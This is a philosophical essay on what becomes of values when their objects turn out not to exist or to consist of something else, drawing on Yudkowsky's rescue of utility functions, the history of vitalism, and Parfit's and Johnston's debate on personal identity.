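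How far this works depends on what the person wanted from God. A mathematician can get most of what she wants from an inaccessible cardinal by reasoning about it. Someone who wanted moral guidance may also get it by reasoning about a perfect being, but reasoning isn't enough for someone who wanted God to hear her prayers or look after her dead son.

### Wanting what could never exist

There could easily have been a cake, but many theologians hold that God is a necessary being, one that exists either in every possible world or in none. A former believer who accepts this definition has to conclude that God was never even possible. Some philosophers argue that libertarian free will is impossible too.

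Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can want something impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions controversy over whether wanting water is the same state of mind as wishing never to have been born. Holbo (2009), in *It's not absurd to desire the impossible*, counts wishing as a form of wanting and says that people may as well wish for a unicorn, since wishing has no downside. He admits that it is hard to say how such desires connect with belief, expectation and action.

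In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) argues that people can fully desire things they could never bring about. The bereaved want the dead person back even though they know nothing can be done, and nobody would call their desire frivolous. Even an odd desire can be serious if it comes from concern for someone else. Milligan imagines a man whose friend has written a paper claiming that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man wants his friend to be right, so if he understands the paper, he also wants Torter to be H2O.

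The example also shows how ordinary it is to want something impossible without knowing it. Philosophers usually hold that a substance that isn't H2O couldn't have been H2O. So if the friend is wrong, the man wanted something that could never have been true, yet his wish was intelligible.

One might object that wanting something means being disposed to act on it, and that nobody is disposed to do what she thinks can't be done. A common reply is that the bereaved *would* act if they believed it could help, so they already have the disposition. Milligan thinks this stretches the idea of a disposition too far, and he borrows part of his case from the philosopher Galen Strawson. A pile of chemicals would applaud at the end of an opera if someone first turned it into a suitable person, but it isn't disposed to applaud now. Milligan prefers to say that a desire doesn't need any disposition to act.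 His claim covers any intelligible state of affairs, which leaves open whether someone who thinks the labels on two photons are meaningless can still want photon A on the left.

A second difficulty is that a preference compares one state with another. According to the standard theory of conditionals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A were true, C would be true" means roughly that C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is trivially true whatever C is. An atheist who thinks God is impossible must then accept both "if God existed, the world would be better" and "if God existed, the world would be worse", so neither sentence can express a preference. She also can't assign a utility to God's existence, because no possible state contains God.

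The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three replies. In one of them, Joshua Mugg (2016) argues that people can set aside the beliefs that would lead to a contradiction and reason with the rest. When Bugs Bunny picks up a hole and throws it at a wall, viewers know that nobody can pick up a hole, but they also know that he can now jump through the wall. This seems to describe accurately how people think, but they still have to decide which beliefs to set aside, and different choices may give different answers about whether the impossible state would be better.

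T. J. Mawson (2012) uses epistemic possibility, which covers whatever could be true for all a person knows. Water couldn't have been anything other than H2O, but before people knew this, they could reasonably consider what would follow if it were something else. An atheist who isn't certain that God is impossible can compare the two cases in the same way.

Kahane (2012) suggests that impossible things may themselves have value. A mathematical proof might be beautiful even if it is invalid. But an admirer of such a proof may be responding to its real parts, such as a clever construction in the second step, and those parts are possible.

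Mawson's reply is the most useful for decisions. Before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, a mathematician could sensibly give the construction a 1% chance and spend a year looking for it. The construction was impossible, but she would calculate its expected value the same way as for something merely absent. After checking the proof, she would have reason to search only in proportion to any doubt that it was sound.

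She may still wish that the construction existed, and that doesn't seem irrational, but it is less clear what she would be wishing for. The same is true of someone who wants her choices to have no prior cause and also to come entirely from her own character, and who then becomes convinced that the two are contradictory. She can understand each half of the wish and still want it. But since she always wanted them together, she may not be able to tell from her old value which half she would rather have.

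## Attaching the old value to something real

A person who can't have what she wanted may be satisfied with something real instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's online reference entry *Rescuing the utility function* that people often don't even need a substitute, because they have had what they wanted all along. If X turns out to consist of Y, by default they should feel about Y as they felt about X. He compares this to a rule in science. An astronomer who puts the Sun at the center still has to explain why it appears to rise and set. Similarly, someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still prefer them after learning what heat is.

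### The discovery that heat is motion

Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world around them to be warm, in the way that a person wants her friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Scientists then propose that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One of these people rejects the theory because picturing a crowd of tiny moving objects gives her no sense of warmth, however fast they move, but the scientists go on to prove it.

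She could react with horror, concluding that the universe contains no real heat, only particles that have no temperature of their own, and that hot water merely tricks her nerves. Or she could conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, so the water is as warm as it ever was. The particle picture doesn't move her because human emotions respond to an instinctive picture of the world, which includes warmth but not particles. She can correct for this by habitually imagining warmth whenever she imagines fast, disordered motion. Yudkowsky doesn't think this is self-deception, since the warmth is there.

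The two reactions agree about the physics. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is really no such thing as heat" is a disguised value judgment, roughly "only heat that is basic to physics can be valuable". Physicists can show that heat isn't basic, but they can't show that only basic things are worth caring about. Insisting on that would also be odd, because nobody had reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the picture human emotions respond to.

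That goes slightly too far. Some metaphysicians deny that any object has parts, and so deny that there are toasters. *How to be an uncompromising revisionary ontologist* begins with the philosopher Karen Bennett's remark that these people never just say "there are no toasters; revise your breakfast plans". They make a claim about what exists and go on using particles arranged like a toaster. Someone could likewise deny that heat exists and still look forward to summer. She makes a value judgment only when she infers that summer is no better than winter.

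### Why consistency doesn't settle it

Yudkowsky admits that both reactions can be consistent. He describes a confused agent who has feelings about warmth, doesn't know what to do with them in a world of particles, and wants to resolve the tension. She could erase those feelings and not want them back, or she could come to feel about disordered motion as she used to feel about warmth. Either resulting agent would be stable, and neither could persuade the other.

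An argument for re-attaching the value therefore has to appeal to people who are still confused. Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't seem sensible to become an agent for whom every outcome is worth zero. Erasing one value doesn't have that result, since someone who stops caring about warmth can still care about her friends. But if warmth can't matter because it has parts, then neither can her friends, who are also made of particles. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to reject the principle for warmth too. The argument is much weaker for souls, because the principle that only real things can matter would still let her care about her friends.

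Even the "should" in this advice may need rescuing, because many people think rightness is a basic property that would move any well-informed agent to act. Yudkowsky accepts that the rescue is circular, since a person uses her unreformed idea of "should" to decide to keep the idea, and her reformed idea then approves of the decision. That may reassure someone who already leans toward keeping the idea, but an agent who had erased it would be just as content with her own position.

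He also suggests asking, as a test, what a person would have valued if she had always known the truth and nobody had told her to be upset about it. The answer is easy for heat, since children now learn in school that heat is the motion of molecules and they still like warm days.

The test doesn't always favor keeping a value. Suppose a man treasures a letter because he thinks his grandfather wrote it, then learns that a dealer forged it. If he had always known, he would never have treasured it, so the test favors giving the value up. That seems right, and it makes the test more useful than a rule that every value must survive.

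### Going back to before the theory

Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose people who valued warmth had accepted this theory and decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could value the nearest real thing to it instead, and Yudkowsky suggests electricity. They would then value a charged battery even though it doesn't keep them warm.

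These people liked warmth before they had heard of caloric, so the sensible course is to return to that earlier feeling and attach it to the motion that really makes things warm. Yudkowsky wants to rescue the feeling, but not every theory that people built on it. If the theory came from a factual mistake, they can admit the mistake.

Yudkowsky applies this to divine command ethics, the view that being good is the same as being what God wants. He says someone who holds this view and stops believing in God has three options. She can go on lamenting a gap that nothing will ever fill. She can keep the theory and look for the nearest thing to God, whose wishes will then determine what is good. Or she can give up the theory, go back to the feelings about right and wrong she had before she learned it, and use them to work out what she should do in the world as she now sees it. Someone settled in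 any of the three wouldn't want to switch, but Yudkowsky expects a person who is still confused to prefer the last.

His list makes retention look worse than it is. Like the boy who finds no cake at home, someone can think that the world would be better with God in it and still carry on as usual. She can also keep that view while going back to her earlier feelings about kindness and cruelty.

Going back to an earlier attitude also requires having had one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they discover that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier attitude to recover. They might settle for a queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows more, but he thinks they would be more likely to ask the queen what to do. Some people may be closer to these aliens than to the believers in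 caloric. A woman whose parents taught her about God before she could talk may never have had a feeling about charity that didn't involve him.

Other theories may be worth keeping whole. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who believes in private property because she thinks effort deserves reward and because her libertarian parents told her, correctly, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. Then she realizes that property consists of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could abandon the idea of ownership or work out her feelings about it from the beginning, but she could also decide that people can own atoms. No factual mistake led her to the theory, so she can keep all of it in her new world model.

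The hard cases are good values that grew out of mistaken beliefs. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology helped turn people against slavery, partly through the belief that God had created all souls equal. Someone who goes back to the feelings she had before theology may find sympathy for her family but not much for strangers. Asking what she would have valued if she had always known the truth has the same weakness, because without the mistaken belief she might never have arrived at equal rights.

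Yudkowsky also gives an opposing argument, without endorsing it, that most of the explicit moral theories people now hold are incoherent, evil or both, so trying to preserve them all would not produce a coherent result. He wants an answer partly because he has proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew all the facts, and its designers would have to tell it which beliefs to keep. He leaves the question open. One suggestion is to work out the results of both policies and let a single person review them and reject any that are horrifying. But he points out that an ancient Greek might have been horrified by how little later people cared for a glorious death in battle.

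If someone based her belief in equal rights on souls, it is fairly natural for her to ask whether she still has other reasons for it, for example that slaves suffer and want to be free as much as anyone else does. If she does, the mistake about souls explains how she came to the belief, but the belief no longer depends on it. The man with noble blood had no such reasons left for his pride.

### Parts and absences

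Yudkowsky's principle applies when an X turns out to consist of Y. If there are no ghosts, they don't consist of anything, so the principle can't help someone who was fond of them.

Caloric didn't exist, but the warmth that people had used it to explain did. By going back to the warmth, they turned the case of a missing entity into an ordinary case of a thing made of parts. This suggests that the method should work whenever people introduced the missing entity to explain something they could already find in the world and already cared about.

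Divine command ethics is partly like this. Kindness exists whether or not anyone commands it, so a former believer can go on valuing it. But she may also have loved God himself, not as an explanation for something else she loved. If she looks for an earlier feeling, she may find loneliness, or awe at the night sky. She could attach her love to the sky, but she may have loved God because she believed he knew and forgave her, which the sky can't do.

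The test gives the same division. If she had always known that there was no God, she would probably have valued kindness and probably wouldn't have loved God, so by this test she should keep valuing kindness and give up her love of God. She might reasonably reply that her upbringing showed her something worth wanting, and that people who never thought of it are in no position to judge. That reply supports retention.

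When two states merge, there is even less in the world to attach the old value to. Someone who wanted photon A on the left has no real feature to transfer her preference to, because the label "A" explained nothing she could observe.

### Deserving the name

David Lewis's *Reduction of Mind* gives a general procedure for deciding whether a real thing is close enough to an old idea to count as the same thing. Lewis is writing about mental states, but he also applies the procedure to chemistry. First, we collect what people commonly believe about the thing, especially its causes and effects. Lewis calls this its role. Then we look for what in the world fills that role. Something that fills it imperfectly may still deserve the name well enough. If nothing comes close, the name refers to nothing.

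Lewis thinks the line between these outcomes is vague. Before chemists understood oxygen, some called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the description is wrong, but the chemists were using the name for a gas they could collect in a jar. Lewis supposes there is no definite answer to whether the name referred to oxygen or to nothing. "Phlogiston" itself more clearly referred to nothing. In *The Myth of Morality*, Richard Joyce groups it with the witches that the Azande, a Central African people, believed in. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard wrote that these witches "cannot exist" as the Azande conceive them.

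Joyce once thought moral terms failed in the same way. In *Metaethical pluralism*, he compares moral skepticism with moral naturalism, the view that properties such as goodness fit within the scientific picture of the world. *Richard Joyce, Essays in Moral Skepticism*, a review by Jessica Isserow (2020), describes the essay as milder than his earlier work. Joyce takes seriously Lewis's proposal, in *Dispositional theories of value*, that some real properties may deserve our moral terms imperfectly but well enough. Lewis preferred this "calm and conservative" response over concluding that nothing is right or wrong, though he suggested that the choice might be "a matter of temperament". Joyce now agrees with that suggestion, and thinks there is no fact about whether the skeptic or the naturalist is correct.

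Isserow suspects that Lewis meant a philosophical temperament. Lewis generally assumed that everyday beliefs are more or less correct, and he tried not to defend any theory that he couldn't believe when he was at his most commonsensical. Someone who works this way has a principled reason to say that moral terms refer to something. But the disagreement then becomes about whether everyday beliefs deserve so much trust, and a person who has just given up belief in souls has a reason to doubt that they do.

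A person can often decide what to value without settling what the name refers to. A chemist who wanted dephlogisticated air because candles burned brightly in it could get everything he wanted from oxygen, whether or not the old name referred to it. A name can also apply to something that lacks what the person valued. Decaffeinated coffee is coffee, but someone who needs to stay awake would be better off with strong tea.

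To assess the objection that reinterpreting a value changes the subject, we can ask what the person wanted the original thing for. Arbital introduces its entry on what people would want if they knew all the facts with the example of someone who asks for orange juice when there isn't any. Lemonade will do if she was thirsty, but not if she was making a cake that needs orange juice. The objection fails for heat, because moving particles melt ice, warm hands and do everything else that people wanted from warmth.

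In other cases the objection is partly right. Suppose someone gave each living thing a value of 10, with 7 points for its ability to grow, heal and respond, and 3 for containing a vital force beyond matter. When she stops believing in the vital force, only the 7 points carry over. If she values a certain painting at 8, she used to prefer saving a tree to saving the painting, and now she should prefer saving the painting. She could restore the old order by giving all 10 points to the tree's abilities, but then she would be valuing them more than she used to.

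Doing that openly is fine, as it is with Lutz's salvaged concept. In a doctoral thesis, the philosopher Wouter Kalf recommends a similar reform, in which people first remove the error from their moral claims and then fully believe them. The objection is stronger against someone who says her values haven't changed at all.

### What the urea synthesis showed

People once used the idea of a vital force to explain both what living things do and what makes them special. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, describes vitalism as a loose group of beliefs that varied from one scientist to another. A common version was that only a force peculiar to living things could produce the compounds found in plants and animals. The Swedish chemist Jakob Berzelius described this force as lying entirely outside the chemical elements and different from their original properties,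 such as gravity.

According to many textbooks, Friedrich Wöhler refuted vitalism in 1828 by making urea, a compound that chemists had obtained only from animals. He had been trying to make the salt ammonium cyanate but kept getting white crystals with none of the expected properties, which he identified as urea. He told Berzelius that he could make it "without need of a kidney or even an animal".

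If Wöhler really made urea from inorganic materials, then the claim that only a vital force can produce organic compounds is false. But a vital force might still exist and do other things. Even the narrower conclusion was open to dispute. Wöhler himself pointed out that chemists always needed an originally organic substance to produce his ingredients, although later historians replied that Carl Wilhelm Scheele had already made them from minerals. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound.

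Berzelius was delighted with Wöhler's synthesis of urea but didn't give up the vital force. Nine years later, he defended it in a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that never mentions Wöhler or the synthesis. The result struck chemists at the time because urea and ammonium cyanate contain the same elements in the same proportions yet behave quite differently. The story that Wöhler had ended the separation between living and non-living chemistry first appeared in print in the 1840s, and popular writers later exaggerated it. Ramberg examined 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996 and found that 30 mention the synthesis.

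Chemists of the period distinguished "organic" bodies from "organized" ones, as the historian Timothy Lipman pointed out. An organic body was a single substance, such as urea, while an organized body was a whole plant or animal, which nobody could make in a laboratory. Someone who revered living things had no reason to revere urea, so she could accept Wöhler's result without changing her values.

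Her position is harder now. *The Death of Vitalism*, a chapter in a LibreTexts online biology textbook, explains that chemists can in principle make every molecule in a cell without using a cell. Lewis thinks it is reasonable to believe that living and dead matter have the same fundamental properties and obey the same laws. If so, living things can differ from dead ones only in how their matter is arranged, what it does and where it came from.

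### A virus, a seed and a synthetic cell

Several of these real differences could become the basis for the special worth of living things. They are metabolism (the chemical activity by which an organism uses energy to maintain itself), continuity with earlier life, the ability to evolve, and the capacity to feel. In everyday cases it hardly matters which one a person chooses. A rabbit has all four and a pebble has none, so she should save the rabbit.

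Unusual cases are different. They include a virus particle outside any host, a dormant seed, and a hypothetical synthetic cell that chemists assembled from non-living ingredients, with genes they designed, and that now feeds and divides like a bacterium.

| What inherits the value | Ranking, best first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Present metabolism | Synthetic cell, seed, virus | The cell is active, the seed almost inactive and the virus inert |
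| Continuity with earlier life | Seed, virus, synthetic cell | The seed grew from its parents' cells, the virus inherited only its genes, and the cell has no ancestors |
| Speed of evolution | Virus, synthetic cell, seed | Viruses generally change fastest, and plants have much longer generations than bacteria |
| Capacity to feel | All three tie | None of them feels anything |

Continuity is the least familiar of the four, but it is a real feature of living things. The LibreTexts chapter includes a student question about why it matters that cytoplasm, the material inside a cell, passes without a break from one generation to the next.

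If the person can't choose among the four, she might try a majority vote. The cell beats the seed on metabolism and evolution. The seed beats the virus on metabolism and continuity. But the virus beats the cell on continuity and evolution, so the vote produces a cycle, like Maurice's preferences among holidays.

She could award points instead, with 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. On metabolism, continuity and evolution together, the cell, the seed and the virus each get 3 points, and the capacity to feel doesn't separate them. If she gives metabolism 10% more weight, the cell wins with 3.2 points, ahead of the seed with 3.1 and the virus with 3. If she keeps the weights equal but adds internal organization, on which the seed comes first and the virus last, the seed wins with 5 points, ahead of the cell with 4 and the virus with 3. So the result depends on the weights and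 on which features she lists, much as the value of a merged life in de Blanc's method depended on how many kinds of soul the believer had recognized.

Lewis once thought that a name refers to nothing if two things fill its role equally well. He later preferred to call the name ambiguous, as with "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two. That seems right about the word, but an ambiguous value gives no guidance when its meanings conflict. In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Matti Eklund (2020) raises a similar worry about morality. If there are many normative properties and they support different instructions, we may be little better off than if there were none.

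The worry is easy to exaggerate, because the person can still act wherever the candidates agree. They agree about rabbits, pebbles and nearly every other choice about living things that she has ever made. She can also value more than one candidate. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who valued "heat" and then learned that chili peppers and fireplaces are hot in physically different ways. He thinks they should by default go on valuing both, though the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. They need to decide how much each is worth only when they have to choose between a spicy dinner and a warm room. Their old value never distinguished the two, so they will have to make a new judgment.

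Organicism, one of the views that *How to be an uncompromising revisionary ontologist* discusses, would set living things apart far more sharply. It holds that only organisms have parts, so a rabbit is a single object, but a toaster is just many particles arranged in a certain way. This would give living things a special status without any vital force. However, it conflicts with what most people believe about toasters, and we would still need an argument that being a single object makes something worth protecting. A virus's status would also depend on whether it counts as an organism, which is no easier to settle than the original question.

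### When the old ranking returns

To restore an old ranking, a candidate has to vary in the right way. Let V(s) be the old value of a thing s, and let f(s) be how much it has of the feature that inherits the value. The person keeps her old strict preferences between the things she can now choose from only if, for every two of them, s and t,

V(s) > V(t) implies f(s) > f(t).

Metabolism passes this test for a rabbit and a pebble. Growth fails it for a dormant seed and a crystal in a strong salt solution, because the crystal grows and the seed doesn't. Someone who used to rank the seed above the crystal because the seed was alive would have to reverse her preference if she valued growth instead.

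No physical feature can restore a preference for a living body with a vital force over an exact physical duplicate without one, because the two share every physical feature. But a vitalist who thought that every living body had the force and nothing else did never had to make that choice. She can lose this preference and still make the same decision in every case she expected to face.

She may have believed that a cell made in a laboratory would lack the vital force, however perfectly it imitated a natural one. If she now values metabolism, she should value the two cells equally. If she values continuity with earlier life, she can go on preferring the natural cell, since the two have different histories even if every atom is in the same place. Many people seem to have a preference of this kind when they pay more for a natural product than for a chemically identical one. But she would need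 some reason to care about a cell's ancestry, and she can no longer say that the ancestors passed on a vital force.

Re-attaching a value can also create a ranking among things that used to count equally. If a body either had the vital force or lacked it, moss and horses had it equally. Metabolism comes in degrees, so ranking living things by how much they have puts the horse above the moss and, gram for gram, a shrew above the horse. She can avoid this by counting any metabolism as enough, but then she has to decide whether a seed still counts after a thousand years in a freezer, when it has almost no metabolism but would sprout if planted.

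## Souls and survival: does value pass to what remains?

Someone who believes in souls usually thinks that a person's soul, memories, character and body all continue together from one day to the next. If she stops believing in souls, she needs to know which of these she cared about when she wanted to survive. If it was her memories and character, she still has them and has lost nothing. If it was the soul, surviving from one day to the next never gave her what she wanted.

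She can't tell from her past choices which it was, because she never had to choose between keeping her soul and keeping the rest. Philosophers have invented cases that separate the two, and the best known is a journey to Mars.

### By ship or by scanner

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a traveler who can reach Mars by spaceship in several weeks or press a green button to start a scanner. The scanner records the exact state of all his cells and destroys his brain and body. A radio message carries the record to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds an exact copy of him out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people regard this as the fastest way to travel. Others think that the traveler dies on Earth and that the man on Mars is someone else,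 who wrongly believes he is the traveler.

A soul would make the two journeys very different. It could presumably stay with the traveler's body on the ship, but it is hard to see how a radio message could carry it. Without souls, the journeys still differ, because the ship takes the same body to Mars and the scanner doesn't. The traveler therefore doesn't have to rank them equally, but he has lost what was probably his main reason for ranking them so far apart.

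Suppose he used to value the survival of his soul at 90, of his memories and character at 9, and of his particular body at 1. The ship was then worth 100 to him and the scanner 9. If he simply subtracts the soul's 90, the ship is worth 10 and the scanner still 9. He still prefers the ship, but by 1 instead of 91.

He may doubt that subtraction is the right response, though. Perhaps his survival is still worth 100 and he was only wrong about why, in which case the 90 points belong to his memories and character, and the scanner is worth 99. Or perhaps he valued his memories and character only because they belonged to someone with a soul, and now both journeys are worth almost nothing. The difference between the journeys is small either way, but it matters a great deal to him whether both are worth about 100 or close to zero.

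### What is left without a soul

On Parfit's view of persons, which he calls reductionism, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He compares persons to nations. France exists, but it isn't something additional to its citizens, its territory and the way the citizens live together. A soul would be a "further fact" about who someone is, beyond the brain, the body and these events. Parfit thinks the idea of a soul is meaningful and that souls might have existed, but he concludes that they don't because we have no good evidence for them.

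Relation R remains, and Parfit thinks it is what matters. It has two parts. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Connectedness is strong if, over any day, a person has at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone has in real life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A man of fifty may remember very little of being thirty, but he is continuous with himself at thirty because he was strongly connected from each day to the next.

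The scanner preserves Relation R, though in an unusual way. Parfit argues that the cause doesn't matter. If artificial eyes gave a blind person the same visual experiences as natural ones, with the same accuracy, he says it would be strange to refuse them because they aren't the normal cause of sight.

Parfit also doubts that there is always a fact about whether someone survives. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), he describes a range of operations that replace some percentage of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If surgeons replace none, the patient clearly survives. If they replace all of them at once, the result is the same as with the scanner. Someone who thinks the scanner kills people, and that there is always an answer, has to believe that at some point in between, replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Nobody could find that point, because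 whoever wakes up will think he is the patient.

A soul could explain such a sharp line, since it would either remain or not. Parfit thinks that if there is no soul, the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in the middle of the range, and the patient can know everything that will happen without answering it. Similarly, if a club starts meeting again after several years and its rules don't cover the case, it can be an empty question whether it is the same club.

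### Dividing in two

Parfit's main argument that identity isn't what matters rests on a case in which one person becomes two. Some people have survived the loss of half their brain. Suppose that each half of a man's brain could support his whole mind, and that surgeons could transplant a half into a new body exactly like his own. If they destroy one half and transplant the other, he survives. If they transplant both halves into different bodies, two people wake up, each with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people and he is one. Neither has a better claim to be him than the other, so it seems neither is him.

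Yet his relation to each of them is the same as his relation to the survivor when only one half succeeded. If that relation contained everything that matters in survival, it still does. Parfit compares the man's position to that of parents in an imaginary community where children without siblings suffer psychological damage and every birth so far has produced twins. These parents may believe that every child needs a twin, but they have no reason to panic if triplets are born, because having at least one sibling is enough.

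One could object that the man survives as both people. The philosopher Mark Johnston allowed for this in his 2010 book, according to *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, compares this to how the tiger survives in both Bengal and Sumatra. If Johnston is right, the case no longer separates identity from Relation R. But the tiger is a species, and most people think of themselves as single individuals. Giving up that view is at least as big a change as accepting that identity doesn't matter.

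The argument from division seems sound. It shows that dividing is about as good as ordinary survival, but not how good ordinary survival is if nobody has a soul.

### The Extreme Claim and the Moderate Claim

Parfit distinguishes two views about this. The Extreme Claim is that if there is no further fact, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. The Moderate Claim is that Relation R gives us such a reason.

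Joseph Butler made a similar complaint about John Locke's theory of identity in the eighteenth century. Richard Swinburne, who believes in the further fact, says of physical and psychological continuity that "in itself surely such continuity has no value". John Perry reaches a similar conclusion without believing in a further fact. He thinks a person has some reason to prevent his own future pain, but no more than he has to prevent a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with his present projects.

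The Extreme Claim is a form of retention. Someone who accepts it still thinks that the further fact would justify special concern, and concludes that nobody has ever had that justification. Someone who accepts the Moderate Claim either transfers the old value to Relation R or thinks that Relation R was what mattered all along.

Parfit once replied to the Extreme Claim by arguing that we couldn't plan, act or even think without psychological continuity. He later accepted that this was a bad reply. Swinburne can agree that continuity is very valuable when the further fact also holds, but deny that it has any value alone. His position has the same structure as the view of the believer who thought happiness counted only in lives with souls.

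Parfit had also compared the further fact to the sun and psychological continuity to the moon in daytime. The moon looks faint beside the sun, but after sunset it may be the brightest thing in the sky. He came to think that Swinburne could reject this comparison too, because "Night is not day." The comparison describes how people's concern might shift after they stop believing in souls, but it doesn't give them a reason to shift their concern.

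A third argument is that parents have special concern for their children without being identical to them, so relations other than identity can apparently justify special concern. An extremist can reply that parents' present concern for their children's future also needs justifying. Concern for a child also differs from concern for oneself. A father may care more about his daughter's pain than about his own, but he can't anticipate feeling it. Perhaps only the further fact could justify anticipation.

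Parfit concluded that both claims are defensible, and he knew of no argument that refuted either. Nearly everyone cares about their own future, but that doesn't help decide between them. As he says, natural selection would have produced this concern whether or not it was justified, since animals without it would have been more likely to die before they reproduced.

Kowalczyk makes a point in a different discussion that makes the Extreme Claim look weaker. Even if immaterial souls were all that existed, we could still ask why it matters whether a later benefit goes to the same soul that bore an earlier burden. So the demand for a justification is just as hard to meet if there are souls. Someone who never asked why she should care about the future of her soul was treating that concern as basic. She could also treat as basic her concern for the person who will have her memories and plans. An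 extremist can reply that justification has to stop somewhere and, for him, it stops at the soul. But he can no longer say that the soul, unlike Relation R, explained why the future mattered.

If Relation R does justify concern, it may justify less of it for the distant future. Connectedness usually weakens over the years, and Parfit argues that a person can therefore rationally care less about himself in forty years than about himself next month. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, finds this hard to accept. If you learned that you would develop Alzheimer's disease and be tortured after losing most of your memories, you would probably be no less horrified than if you expected to keep them. Steuwer thinks that people want to stay connected to their past but that their concern for themselves doesn't depend on it, just as parents want their children to be happy and successful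 but don't stop loving them if they turn out to be neither. This seems right about connectedness. But an Alzheimer's patient can still be psychologically continuous with her younger self, so the argument doesn't rule out that concern depends on continuity, the other half of Relation R.

### Parfit's glass tunnel

Giving up his belief in the further fact changed how Parfit felt about his own life. He had felt imprisoned in himself, as if he were moving faster every year through a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared, and he wrote, "I now live in the open air." Other people seemed closer, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about their lives.

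Death also seemed less bad to him. Instead of telling himself that he would be dead, he could say that no future experiences would be connected to his present ones in certain direct ways. Some indirect connections would remain, since people would remember him and might act on his advice.

He didn't lose his concern altogether. He said he would still be greatly distressed to learn that he would later be in great pain, and he expected always to have some doubt. He thought he might be afraid to press the green button, much as he was afraid when he looked down from a skyscraper window, though he knew he was safe. By 1995 he was writing that people's anticipatory concern for their own futures might come to be "seen to have no ground", which is close to the Extreme Claim.

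Parfit presents this as how the view affected him and allows that it may affect others differently. A study of Buddhist monastics, who learn a similar view, found no such relief from the fear of death. Using the new description to argue that death is less bad also conflicts with Parfit's own view that what matters is reality, not how we describe it. If both descriptions are of the same event, the event is equally bad under either. The new one can only correct a mistake that the old one encouraged, such as the belief that death destroys a soul. Hummel, in *Survival by Redescription*, adds that a fact may be bad even if the facts that make it up are not, so death could be bad even if Relation R is what matters and part of it continues.

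### The argument from below

Hummel's objection comes from a longer dispute between Parfit and Johnston. Parfit's reasoning, which Johnston calls the argument from below, has three steps:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, such as physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
3. So personal identity doesn't matter. What matters can only be one or more of the facts it consists in.

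Two imaginary operations make the argument persuasive. A patient's brain cells all have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. In the first operation, they work in a hundred stages, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting its replacement. In the second, they remove the whole brain and then insert the same replacements. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain may say the patient survives the first operation, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but dies in the second. Yet the operations differ only in the order in which surgeons remove and insert the parts. It is hard to believe that this order could matter as much as the difference between life and death.

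Johnston argues in the opposite direction, "from above". He accepts that the brain's continuity has no importance in itself. But if a person can go on existing only with the same brain, and going on existing matters, then the brain's continuity matters for that reason. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that moving particles inherit the value of warmth.

Kowalczyk gives an example in which most people would side with Johnston. Suppose pain turns out to be the firing of one kind of nerve fiber, called C-fibers, and another kind differs only in being slightly thicker and having an insulating layer. The insulation is unimportant in itself, but it matters very much if fibers without it produce pain and fibers with it don't. Kowalczyk concludes that Parfit's argument can be run in reverse unless Parfit gives a further reason to believe that the cause of Relation R is unimportant.

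Johnston also argues that step 2 leads to an absurd conclusion. If everything consists of fundamental particles, and only what a thing consists of can matter, then only particles can matter. But a particle's path through space has no importance in itself, so nothing would matter. Johnston thinks we should reject step 2 instead. A painting may be valuable for its own sake even though its canvas and paint are not.

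This refutes step 2 as it stands. A child's agony matters, whatever we think of the particles in her nerves.

### A copse and its trees

Parfit accepted that the principle isn't true in general, but argued that it still holds when the relation between the two facts is conceptual. Suppose you know that several trees are growing close together on a hill, and someone tells you there is a copse there. You have learned nothing new about the hill, only that people call such a group of trees a copse. If the trees don't matter, the copse can't matter either, because that would make the word more important than what it describes.

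But the restricted principle doesn't apply to particles, so Johnston's absurd conclusion no longer follows. Someone who understood English perfectly and knew how every particle in a woman's body was moving still couldn't work out everything about her without other sciences, such as biology and psychology.

Parfit uses an everyday example to show which questions are conceptual. If you ask a doctor whether a treatment will hurt, you are asking what will happen. But if you always get seasick on the ferry and wonder whether that feeling counts as pain, you already know what will happen and are asking about a word. In his view, someone who knows exactly what the scanner does and still asks "Will the man on Mars be me?" is also asking about a word.

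Johnston answered that reductionism isn't a conceptual truth. Nobody could discover that there are no souls just by thinking about the word "person". Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, agrees. He points out that Parfit rejects souls for lack of evidence and says good evidence of reincarnation would have supported them. Hidalgo concludes that Parfit's reply fails. Johnston has also questioned what imaginary cases can reveal about our concepts. He told The ORB in an interview that people apply terms using rough criteria that work well enough in ordinary cases, not by grasping necessary and sufficient conditions.

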